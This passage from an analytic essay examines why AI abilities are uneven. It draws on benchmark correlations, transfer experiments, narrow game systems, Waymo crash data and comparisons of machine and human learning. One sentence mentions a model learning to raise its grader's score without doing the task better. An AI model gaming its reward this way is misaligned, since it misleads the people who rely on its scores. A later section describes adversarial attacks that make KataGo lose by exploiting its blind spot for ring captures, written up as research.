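Scores on some benchmarks can also help predict scores on others. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tasks of many steps, hid one at a time, and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead accounted for 81%, but did worse than the average under some other statistical methods. Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal, from simple benchmarks and from models no stronger than GPT-3.5. These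 results are hard to reconcile with the view that progress in one ability does little to predict progress in others. But both studies used tasks that a model can do on a computer, and nearly all of them involved text.

### What the general factor leaves over

Krakauer also looked for specialisation underneath the general factor. He subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, with 7 of them negative. That average is weak evidence of specialisation, because the subtraction nearly guarantees it. The five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the component, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pattern among the pairs is more informative, though it's hard to put much weight on it with only 19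 models. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

Epoch AI found a second component that was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to be strong as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

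Creativity shows a similar pattern. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested how many distinct ideas 30 versions of 19 models could list in answer to general questions and to scientific ones, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. The two scores correlated at 0.76, so either one accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. OpenAI's models did relatively better on the general questions and Anthropic's on the scientific ones, even though the two tasks had nearly identical formats. A model's creativity also varied from one scientific field to the next.

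### Rising together while staying far apart

Suppose three models and a group of people take a test of mathematics and a test of manipulation, meaning the handling of physical objects.

| | Mathematics | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 40 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 8 |
| Model C | 90 | 12 |
| People | 60 | 95 |

Across the three models, the correlation between mathematics and manipulation scores is above 0.999, and a single factor explains almost all the variation. Yet Model C scores one and a half times as high as people in mathematics and about an eighth as high in manipulation. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting the models' average on each test and dividing by the spread, which removes all information about how far the models are from people.

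A forecaster could correctly conclude from this example that the two abilities rise together, but wrongly expect human-level manipulation soon. On the line that best fits the three models, manipulation rises by about 0.14 points for each extra point in mathematics. A model with a perfect 100 in mathematics would score about 13 in manipulation, and it would need about 685 in mathematics to reach the human score of 95.

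Premise 2 is false if "rise in step" means that better models tend to be better at everything, because machine abilities mostly do rise together in that sense, at least on computer tasks. But the premise is true if the phrase means that machines reach the human level in different abilities at about the same time, which they don't. The rest of the modular argument depends only on this second meaning, though a forecaster can still extrapolate from abilities that rise together.

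Haznitrama and colleagues found a real case like the invented one. They gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people, including pattern puzzles and a search for tokens hidden in boxes. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so the new tests seem to fit the general factor well. The models' performance relative to people was much less even.

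On pattern puzzles written as text, human volunteers averaged about 44% and GPT-5 scored between 54% and 61%. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, people scored 81%, but models generally did worse than they had with text. In the box search, several models scored close to zero on the hard picture version, even though their input included every earlier move. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture. People averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The main difficulty for people was remembering, while models had trouble using information already in their input. Only 11 people did the box search. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of these gaps.

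### Whether training on one task improves others

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and companies do all of it because customers want every ability. Epoch AI slightly favours the contingent world because of Claudiness and because developers are buying so much specialised training data. It accepts that neither is strong evidence. A company might buy specialised data even if training on it improved every ability.

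The direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it gets better at another. Researchers call this transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other areas. Because these models differed in many ways, the team also ran a controlled experiment, training versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often got worse at other things.

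*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) compares the effects of practice in six areas, using 92,000 problems with checkable answers. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when they practised on problems from other areas, but they made meaningful progress at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practised on those tasks. The first three subjects are more common in the text that models first learn from. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens general habits, such as checking a step before moving on, which help only where the model already knows enough to apply them.

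Reasoning at length is the most obvious habit that might transfer, but its effect, too, depends on the task. In the creativity study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 18 valid ideas per scientific question in its normal mode and between 31 and 35 when it reasoned before answering. But when Haznitrama and colleagues switched reasoning off in four models, accuracy on multiple-choice text puzzles rose. These results compare ways of running a model, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

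In the experiments, training in one subject helps with others, but it helps most with subjects the model already knows something about, and whether it helps at all can depend on the training method. These results fit neither of Epoch AI's worlds very well. A forecaster who sees rapid progress in mathematics has good reason to expect some progress in programming, but much less reason to expect progress in folding laundry, which neither experiment tested.

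### Why the profiles are uneven

The simplest explanation is the supply of data. Models learn a great deal about what people write down, photograph or record, and little about the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, for example, that systems do worse in languages less common in their training data. Investment should shrink such gaps, because a company can pay people to write and translate.

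Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that some of the missing data is harder to get. Text records what people concluded much more often than how they noticed a mistake or decided to try something else. In their example, leading models of late 2025 built a web application for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for the board and the draggable pieces, but often included impossible positions and didn't check them with the chess software they had already loaded. They propose training models on records of thinking, such as people talking through a problem, eye movements and brain activity. Nobody has collected such data at the necessary scale, so we don't know whether money would solve this.

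Mineault and colleagues do have one piece of evidence that the problem has persisted despite a lot of investment. If a system makes fatal errors at a constant rate and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. If it repairs its mistakes, its success rate will fall more slowly as tasks get longer. To measure this, they divided the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time by the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A constant error rate gives a ratio of about 0.3, and a slower decline gives a lower one. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the 50% length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed near 0.2, compared with 0.04 for people.

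This suggests that models have become much less likely to make mistakes but not much better at recovering from them. However, the human figure may overstate how well people recover. A mixture of strong and weak workers produces the same slow decline even if none of them ever repairs a mistake, because the weak ones fail early and the strong ones finish the long tasks.

A second cause is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. The tasks that suit training best have answers that everybody agrees on, and checks that are fast, reliable, easy to run in bulk and able to rank one attempt above another. Karpathy similarly wrote that year that ordinary software automates what people can specify,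 while neural networks automate what they can verify.

Investment can move some tasks into this category. Programmers can write new automatic checks, and a second model can grade work that has no single right answer, as a model did for coherence and novelty in the creativity study. The quality of the grader then limits the training, and a model may learn to score higher without doing the task better. Investment can do little to speed up slow feedback in areas such as business strategy.

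Even with perfect data and checks, developers have limited training effort to divide among abilities. Wesley Shu and Peng Wei (2026) formalize this in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Each ability has a direction in which changing the network's parameters would improve it fastest. The more closely this direction lines up with the one that most reduces the network's training errors, the larger the ability's share of the training effort. Shu and Wei prove that shares that stay unequal for long enough produce unequal gains, and that when the total effort is fixed, a larger share for one ability leaves less for the rest. The exception is when abilities overlap. Work on mathematics also helps programming if their best directions are less than 90 degrees apart, but harms it if they are more than 90 degrees apart.

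Much of this conclusion follows from the paper's assumptions, including that an ability's gains are roughly proportional to its share of the effort. The paper also tests none of its predictions. Burnell and colleagues offer a hint that such trade-offs exist. In their data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50).

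If a company doubles its spending but keeps the same priorities, neglected abilities still get the same small share, and Shu and Wei predict that its models' abilities will stay uneven. Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue for as long as developers can afford to work on everything at once, but if the link between abilities is more contingent than deep, they will have to pay for each gain separately. Developers would then start with the gaps customers care about most. Some gaps may require new methods as well as money. With current methods, for example, more training before release doesn't enable a model to keep learning afterward.

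The oldest explanation of why machines do some tasks well and others badly is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors' sight and movement improved over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are refined and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people find it difficult, even though it may be a simpler problem.

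The paradox now holds for some abilities better than others. A classification that Mineault and colleagues adapt from earlier work puts visual perception and face recognition among the abilities where AI is strongest, motor coordination among those with partial progress, and touch among those that researchers have rarely explored. The availability of data can explain this difference, but evolutionary age can't, because vision is as ancient as movement. The internet holds billions of photographs but almost no recordings of the forces on a person's fingertips. Companies can collect such recordings by paying people to operate robots, but each hour of recording takes an hour of someone's time, which is much slower than copying web pages.

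The pattern may also be weaker than it seems, because people mostly discuss the tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias in benchmarks, where the tests that get the most attention are those the best models do badly on.

Some of the unevenness would remain however much developers invested, because it comes from measuring machines against people, who have poor memories compared with computers but very good hands compared with robots. More investment might raise all of a machine's weak abilities to the human level, but no developer would reduce its recall of facts to match. The machine would then be level with people in some abilities and still far ahead in others.

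## What narrow systems showed

Narrow systems have the longest record of overtaking people, and how fast they did it is puzzling. Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* begins with Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between an average person and Einstein should be tiny on any scale that includes mice, because human brains differ very little from each other compared with how much they differ from a mouse's. On this view, if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it could pass the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

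Alexander had found this convincing, and computer Go seemed to support it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

But Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, found that machines had usually crossed the human range slowly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that chess programs took roughly 40 years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, about the level of a world champion. A beginner is rated about 800. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range.

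The group's later estimates start from weaker players and are longer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives 49 years, from a 1957 program rated about 800 to 2006, when Rybka overtook the highest human rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years. Estimates for other tasks vary widely, from about two decades for StarCraft (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, AI Impacts, 2020) to three years for sorting photographs into categories (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AI Impacts, 2020). *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (AI Impacts) covers the diagnosis of an eye disease.

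| Task | Part of the human range | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner to better than anyone | About 49 |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner to better than anyone | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

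These are rough figures. The 1957 chess rating, for example, comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no source. The rows also cover different parts of the human range, so the shorter times don't necessarily mean faster progress.

### Why the crossing took decades

One of Alexander's explanations is that a single task draws on widely varying sub-abilities. In 2017 he thought self-driving cars were already much better than people at split-second reactions and at not getting lost, but much worse at coping with ice or an animal running into the street. On this view, the cars' overall performance fell between that of the worst and best human drivers because they were superhuman at some parts of driving and subhuman at others, without being at a human level in any particular part.

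This could slow the crossing. Suppose the worst human driver scores 80 and the best 120, and that a car's score is the average of ten sub-abilities. If all ten improve by 10 points a year, the car crosses the range in four years. If nine stop improving and the tenth continues at that rate, the average rises by 1 point a year and the crossing takes 40 years.

Alexander wasn't satisfied with this explanation because it seemed too much of a coincidence that "way superhuman" and "way subhuman" performances should so often average out within the human range. A reader called alexsloat replied that people only stage contests that both sides might win, so nobody holds a match between a person and a computer at compiling spreadsheets.

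That reply explains why so many famous contests were close, but it works less well for chess, which programmers took up decades before they could challenge a champion. It may apply better to the choice of tasks in the table. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its best-documented cases are board games and that it hadn't properly investigated arithmetic. The first electronic computers, in the 1940s, were already far faster at sums than any person, so machines crossed the human range in almost no time.

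Another reader, cnq7, suggested an explanation that doesn't involve sub-abilities. Early chess programs worked mainly by checking every sequence of moves to a certain depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further takes about 35 times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, each extra move requires about ten years of hardware progress. Skipping lines that can't affect the choice can cut the factor to about six and the time to about five years. Exponentially faster hardware therefore increased search depth only slowly and steadily.

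The long crossing times are therefore weak evidence for premise 1, because slow methods could produce them even if playing chess were a single ability. The systems themselves give more direct evidence.

### Deep Blue and the Atari agents

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second. It learned very little from experience, because engineers and grandmasters had supplied most of its chess knowledge by hand. AI Impacts doesn't count the match as the point when computers overtook the best human players, since winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

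Alexander points out that even after Deep Blue's victory, people remained better at parts of chess, and a person working with a computer could beat either alone. Players also developed "anti-computer" strategies, such as locking the pawns together so that the important plans took longer to unfold than a program could foresee. In 2017 another of Alexander's readers noted that the best programs still misjudged some fortresses, which are endgame positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, even though people could solve them.

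DeepMind's Atari agent of 2015 learned much more for itself. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score, and used the same learning algorithm and settings for all 49 games. It played each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored about 400 points to the tester's 32 in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

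The difference between those two games shows why the same way of learning can work well on one task and fail on another. Random movements in Breakout soon hit a brick and earn a point, so training can reinforce the movements that led to it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring anything. Random movements almost never do all of that, and without points the agent had nothing to learn from, whereas a person who sees the key can guess that it's worth having.

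In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on every game in a larger set of 57, including Montezuma's Revenge. It gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and adjusted how much it explored as it trained. But the slowest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at 60 frames a second. The human tester behind the original comparison had practised each game for about two hours. Agent57 outscored people but was much worse at learning from limited experience.

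### One method for many games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, began with the rules of Go and no human games. It learned by playing against itself, a method that *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes as a loop:

1. A neural network estimates which moves are promising in a position and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone.
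3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network towards the moves that the search chose and the results of the games. The loop then begins again with a stronger network.

In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the program, so the examples progress from easy to hard. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, whereas someone who played ten games a day for 40 years would play only 146,000. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee, a result that Hanson and Yudkowsky have interpreted differently. An AlphaGo Zero that trained for longer won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

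In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which used much the same loop to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It overtook the leading chess program within hours, but in that time it played tens of millions of games using thousands of specialised chips. A successor, MuZero, learned all three board games and the 57 Atari games without being given the rules, by building its own model of what each move would lead to.

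AlphaZero and MuZero are strong evidence against the idea that every ability needs its own method. Engineers had spent decades refining chess programs with knowledge that was useless for Go, and a single algorithm then surpassed people at both. But the abilities remained separate. DeepMind trained a new network for each board game, and the one that learned chess couldn't play Go. A person who learns chess before Go already has some idea of what a turn, an opponent and a sacrifice are.

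A breakthrough can be good evidence for forecasting progress on some tasks and poor evidence for others. Superhuman chess and shogi followed superhuman Go within two months. All three games have exact rules, a clear winner and a board that both players can see, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Success at these games was less informative about tasks without those properties.

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game played in real time, with most of the map hidden from each player. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned from recordings of human matches, and then many versions of it played each other, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that in 2019 AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players on the European servers. That put it among roughly the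 best 135 players, but not above all of them.

It's less clear which ability produced those results. An earlier AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in December 2018, and many observers argued that it won because it could control its army faster and more precisely than any person. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this was mostly correct. For the later games, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in five seconds and made it move its view around the map as people do. Without such limits, AlphaStar could have won with superhuman control and only ordinary strategy, and the win would have looked like evidence that it was superhuman at both.

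AlphaStar also had a weakness that a person could find during a game. *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* (Shamus, 2019) describes how Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the two professionals, won a final game against it. MaNa repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a small force in a flying transport. AlphaStar's much larger army kept turning back to defend, which gave him time to build a stronger army.

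The next gain was in sample efficiency. EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, practiced each of 26 Atari games for about two hours, roughly as long as the human tester had. It beat the human score in the median game. The 2015 agent had needed about 500 times as much data for similar results. So machine learning can succeed with far less experience than earlier systems used, at least for simple games. But the 26 games didn't include Montezuma's Revenge, and EfficientZero scored almost nothing in Private Eye, a detective game in which points are also hard to find.

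DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known example outside games. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its second version learned from around 170,000 known structures, and in a 2020 competition many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its accuracy fell for proteins with few known relatives, because it relies on comparisons between related sequences. It also wasn't designed to predict how a single mutation would change a protein's shape.

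AlphaFold fits alexsloat's point well. Biologists find protein structures with X-rays and electron microscopes, which can take months or years, and hardly anyone tries to work them out by reading the sequence. AlphaFold therefore had no wide range of human skill to surpass gradually, as it would have in a decades-long contest with people.

### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

A system can also be strong at some parts of a single game and weak at others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. The attacking program instead learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position.

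In Go, players capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time. But for most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which took over an hour on powerful home computers.

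The attacking program is terrible at ordinary Go. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Yet the program beats KataGo, which would easily beat Wang. No single rating of Go strength can fit all three results, because Wang's rating would have to be both higher and lower than KataGo's.

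People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned it from the program's games. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without further computer help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. He even won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

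KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions like these. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against one newer version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same version on a stronger setting. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

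Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences:

- **More practice against rings.** KataGo's developer kept adding such positions to its training. A new attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each attacker, and then a new attacker trained against it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. But a fresh attacker, with less than 5% of its training compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched relatively little.
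- **A different kind of network.** The team suspected that KataGo's network, a type often used for images, might be causing the problem. They trained a professional-level program on a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it lost to ring attacks too.

One attacker also found an unrelated weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from taking one back. The defences made attacks harder and blocked the known ones, but they didn't make KataGo reliable at handling rings in general. KataGo's first official version to support transformers came out in July 2026. It is stronger than earlier versions, but the 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect the change of design to fix the weakness with rings.

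KataGo's developer offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Fights between large groups vary enormously. Self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well, but it rarely produces rings, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough to fights over rings. A person who understands capturing can apply that understanding to a ring after a short explanation.

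KataGo is good evidence that skills are separable. Within the same game, the same network was superhuman at one version of a task and worse than a beginner at another. This is weaker evidence that people have no such blind spots, because nobody can make a frozen copy of a champion and play it millions of times to find a mistake, and a champion who lost to a trick would remember it in the next game.

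Go professionals also continued to improve. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start. He had put his chances at about 10%, according to *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (Chosun Online, 2026). The same article reports that the current KataGo could give the 2016 AlphaGo a head start of about three stones and still play it evenly. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang credited ten years of training with AI, and thought that without it Shin would have found it difficult to win even with three stones. Machines that surpass the best human players can therefore also help them improve.

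### Self-driving cars in 2026

In 2017, Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had stalled somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers. That is no longer true of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles in five American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

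El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 crashes causing any injury per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The cars' advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, 96% fewer than the 404 expected for human drivers. For crashes involving motorcyclists, the reduction was 82%.

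These are Waymo's own calculations, and they depend on how it estimates the human crash rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that the company applies a 32% correction for injury crashes that people don't report. Without it, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters, so the correction can't account for most of the difference.

A more independent study, by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

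Critics also dispute what the comparison measures. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars are being compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Critics say the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters when asking whether the software drives better than a careful person in an equally good car, but less to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and the average driver.

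Deaths are too rare to be used on their own to compare Waymo with human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so only about three would be expected if people had driven the distance Waymo has covered.

Alexander's description of an uneven driver still has some merit. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in this data drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. In May 2026 the company suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Federal records showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the suspension may have been a precaution. But a licensed driver is expected to handle cones and lane closures without weeks of preparation. Waymo's crash rates also count only the trips its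 cars make, so the company can keep its average performance high by avoiding roads they handle badly.

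## Ways of learning in which general-purpose models lead or trail people

A general-purpose model does nearly all of its learning before anyone uses it, while people go on learning all their lives. Which of them learns better depends on what "better" means. Suppose Maria and a computer program both learn to recognise birds by their songs. Maria listens to 200 recordings over six weeks and can then name 50 species with 90% accuracy. The program trains on a million recordings in an afternoon and can then name 6,000 species with 95% accuracy. A year later, Maria still knows her birds and has learned four more. The program's owner has also trained it on new species, and it now mixes up the old ones.

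Who learned better depends on the yardstick:

- Fewer examples: Maria needed four recordings per species, and the program needed about 167.
- Less time: the program took an afternoon, and Maria took six weeks.
- Higher final skill: the program made half as many mistakes.
- Wider range: the program learned 120 times as many species.
- Longer retention: Maria kept her old birds while adding new ones.

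Whether machines learn better or worse than people depends on what is being compared, and the answer can reverse even within a single experiment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, but the example shows how a machine can make faster progress and still end up with a worse result.

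### Absorbing facts from text

A language model learns a fact from repeated mentions in its training text, because each mention changes the model's parameters only slightly. Rare facts therefore cause few changes. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 on BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BLOOM answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when roughly ten training documents were relevant to the answer, and over 55% when roughly 10,000 were.

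People need far fewer repetitions than models to learn a fact. Someone who hears once that the neighbours have had twins will probably remember it. People can also usually reverse a fact, which has been surprisingly hard for models. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when they named the parent and asked for the celebrity. Models can easily reverse a fact that is stated in their input, so the weakness seems to lie in how training stores facts.

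General-purpose models lead people in the range of subjects they can learn. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. When researchers built it in late 2023, experts scored 65% in their own fields and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year the best models had passed the experts, according to Margondai and colleagues. The questions test reasoning as well as absorbed facts, but one model answered questions in all three subjects, while each expert only had to know one.

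Models also learn faster than people, if we count calendar time. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read that much.

### Learning from material in the input

In-context learning needs much less text. The best-known test uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and had them translate new sentences. One person studied the same material to provide a human baseline.

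The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shared with a correct version. The person scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, while the best models scored 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could process the whole grammar at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person. It took far less time than a person needs to read a grammar of several hundred pages.

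Almost all the benefit of giving Gemini the book came from its example sentences, which come with translations, rather than from the linguist's explanations. Seth Aycock and colleagues found this in 2024 by testing the two separately. An ordinary translation program trained on the example sentences did about as well as a language model with the whole book. So the models had learned to translate from a small number of examples, which is still impressive, but they had made little use of rules such as where Kalamang puts its verbs.

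Newer tests make it harder to succeed by imitating examples. In CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in early 2026, experts supply new material, such as an invented set of rules, along with problems that nobody could solve without it. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the problems. Models have improved a great deal since then. CL-bench also has no score for people working from the same documents, so the result shows only that the problems were hard for these models.

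### Learning language from a child's supply of words

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Margondai and colleagues say that language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Llama 3 trained on over 100,000 times as many.

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, and much of the text is speech or writing for children. The organisers then test the model's grammar and comprehension. It passes one kind of item if it assigns a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" than to "The keys to the cabinet is rusty".

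The best entries in 2023 outscored some models trained on trillions of words, which suggests that much of the usual training data isn't necessary for learning grammar. But the winners had gone over the same text hundreds of times, and children don't get that kind of repetition. In 2024 the organisers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, so entrants were partly making up for a lack of words with extra computation. For the 2025 competition, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

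Attempts to copy childhood more closely did badly. Many entrants in 2023 ordered their training text from simple to complex, and most gained little or nothing. In 2024 the organisers added a track for models that learned from pictures as well as words, and no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Margondai and colleagues conclude that models trained on this little data rarely match those trained on far more. People therefore still need fewer examples than models to learn language, and far fewer if the goal is everything a 13-year-old can do with it.

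### Inferring a rule from a few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. By this definition, a Go program that has played millions of games may have very little intelligence even if it is extremely skilled.

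Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure the kind of learning he had in mind. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, perhaps by filling each closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules have more steps or depend on context.

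In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that two human testers scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1. Less committed people do worse; Solim LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that online volunteers solved about 64% of a public set of the harder puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, although some people solved essentially every puzzle.

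*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most programs scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. Then developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, and scores rose quickly. The best systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, both well above the average person's score.

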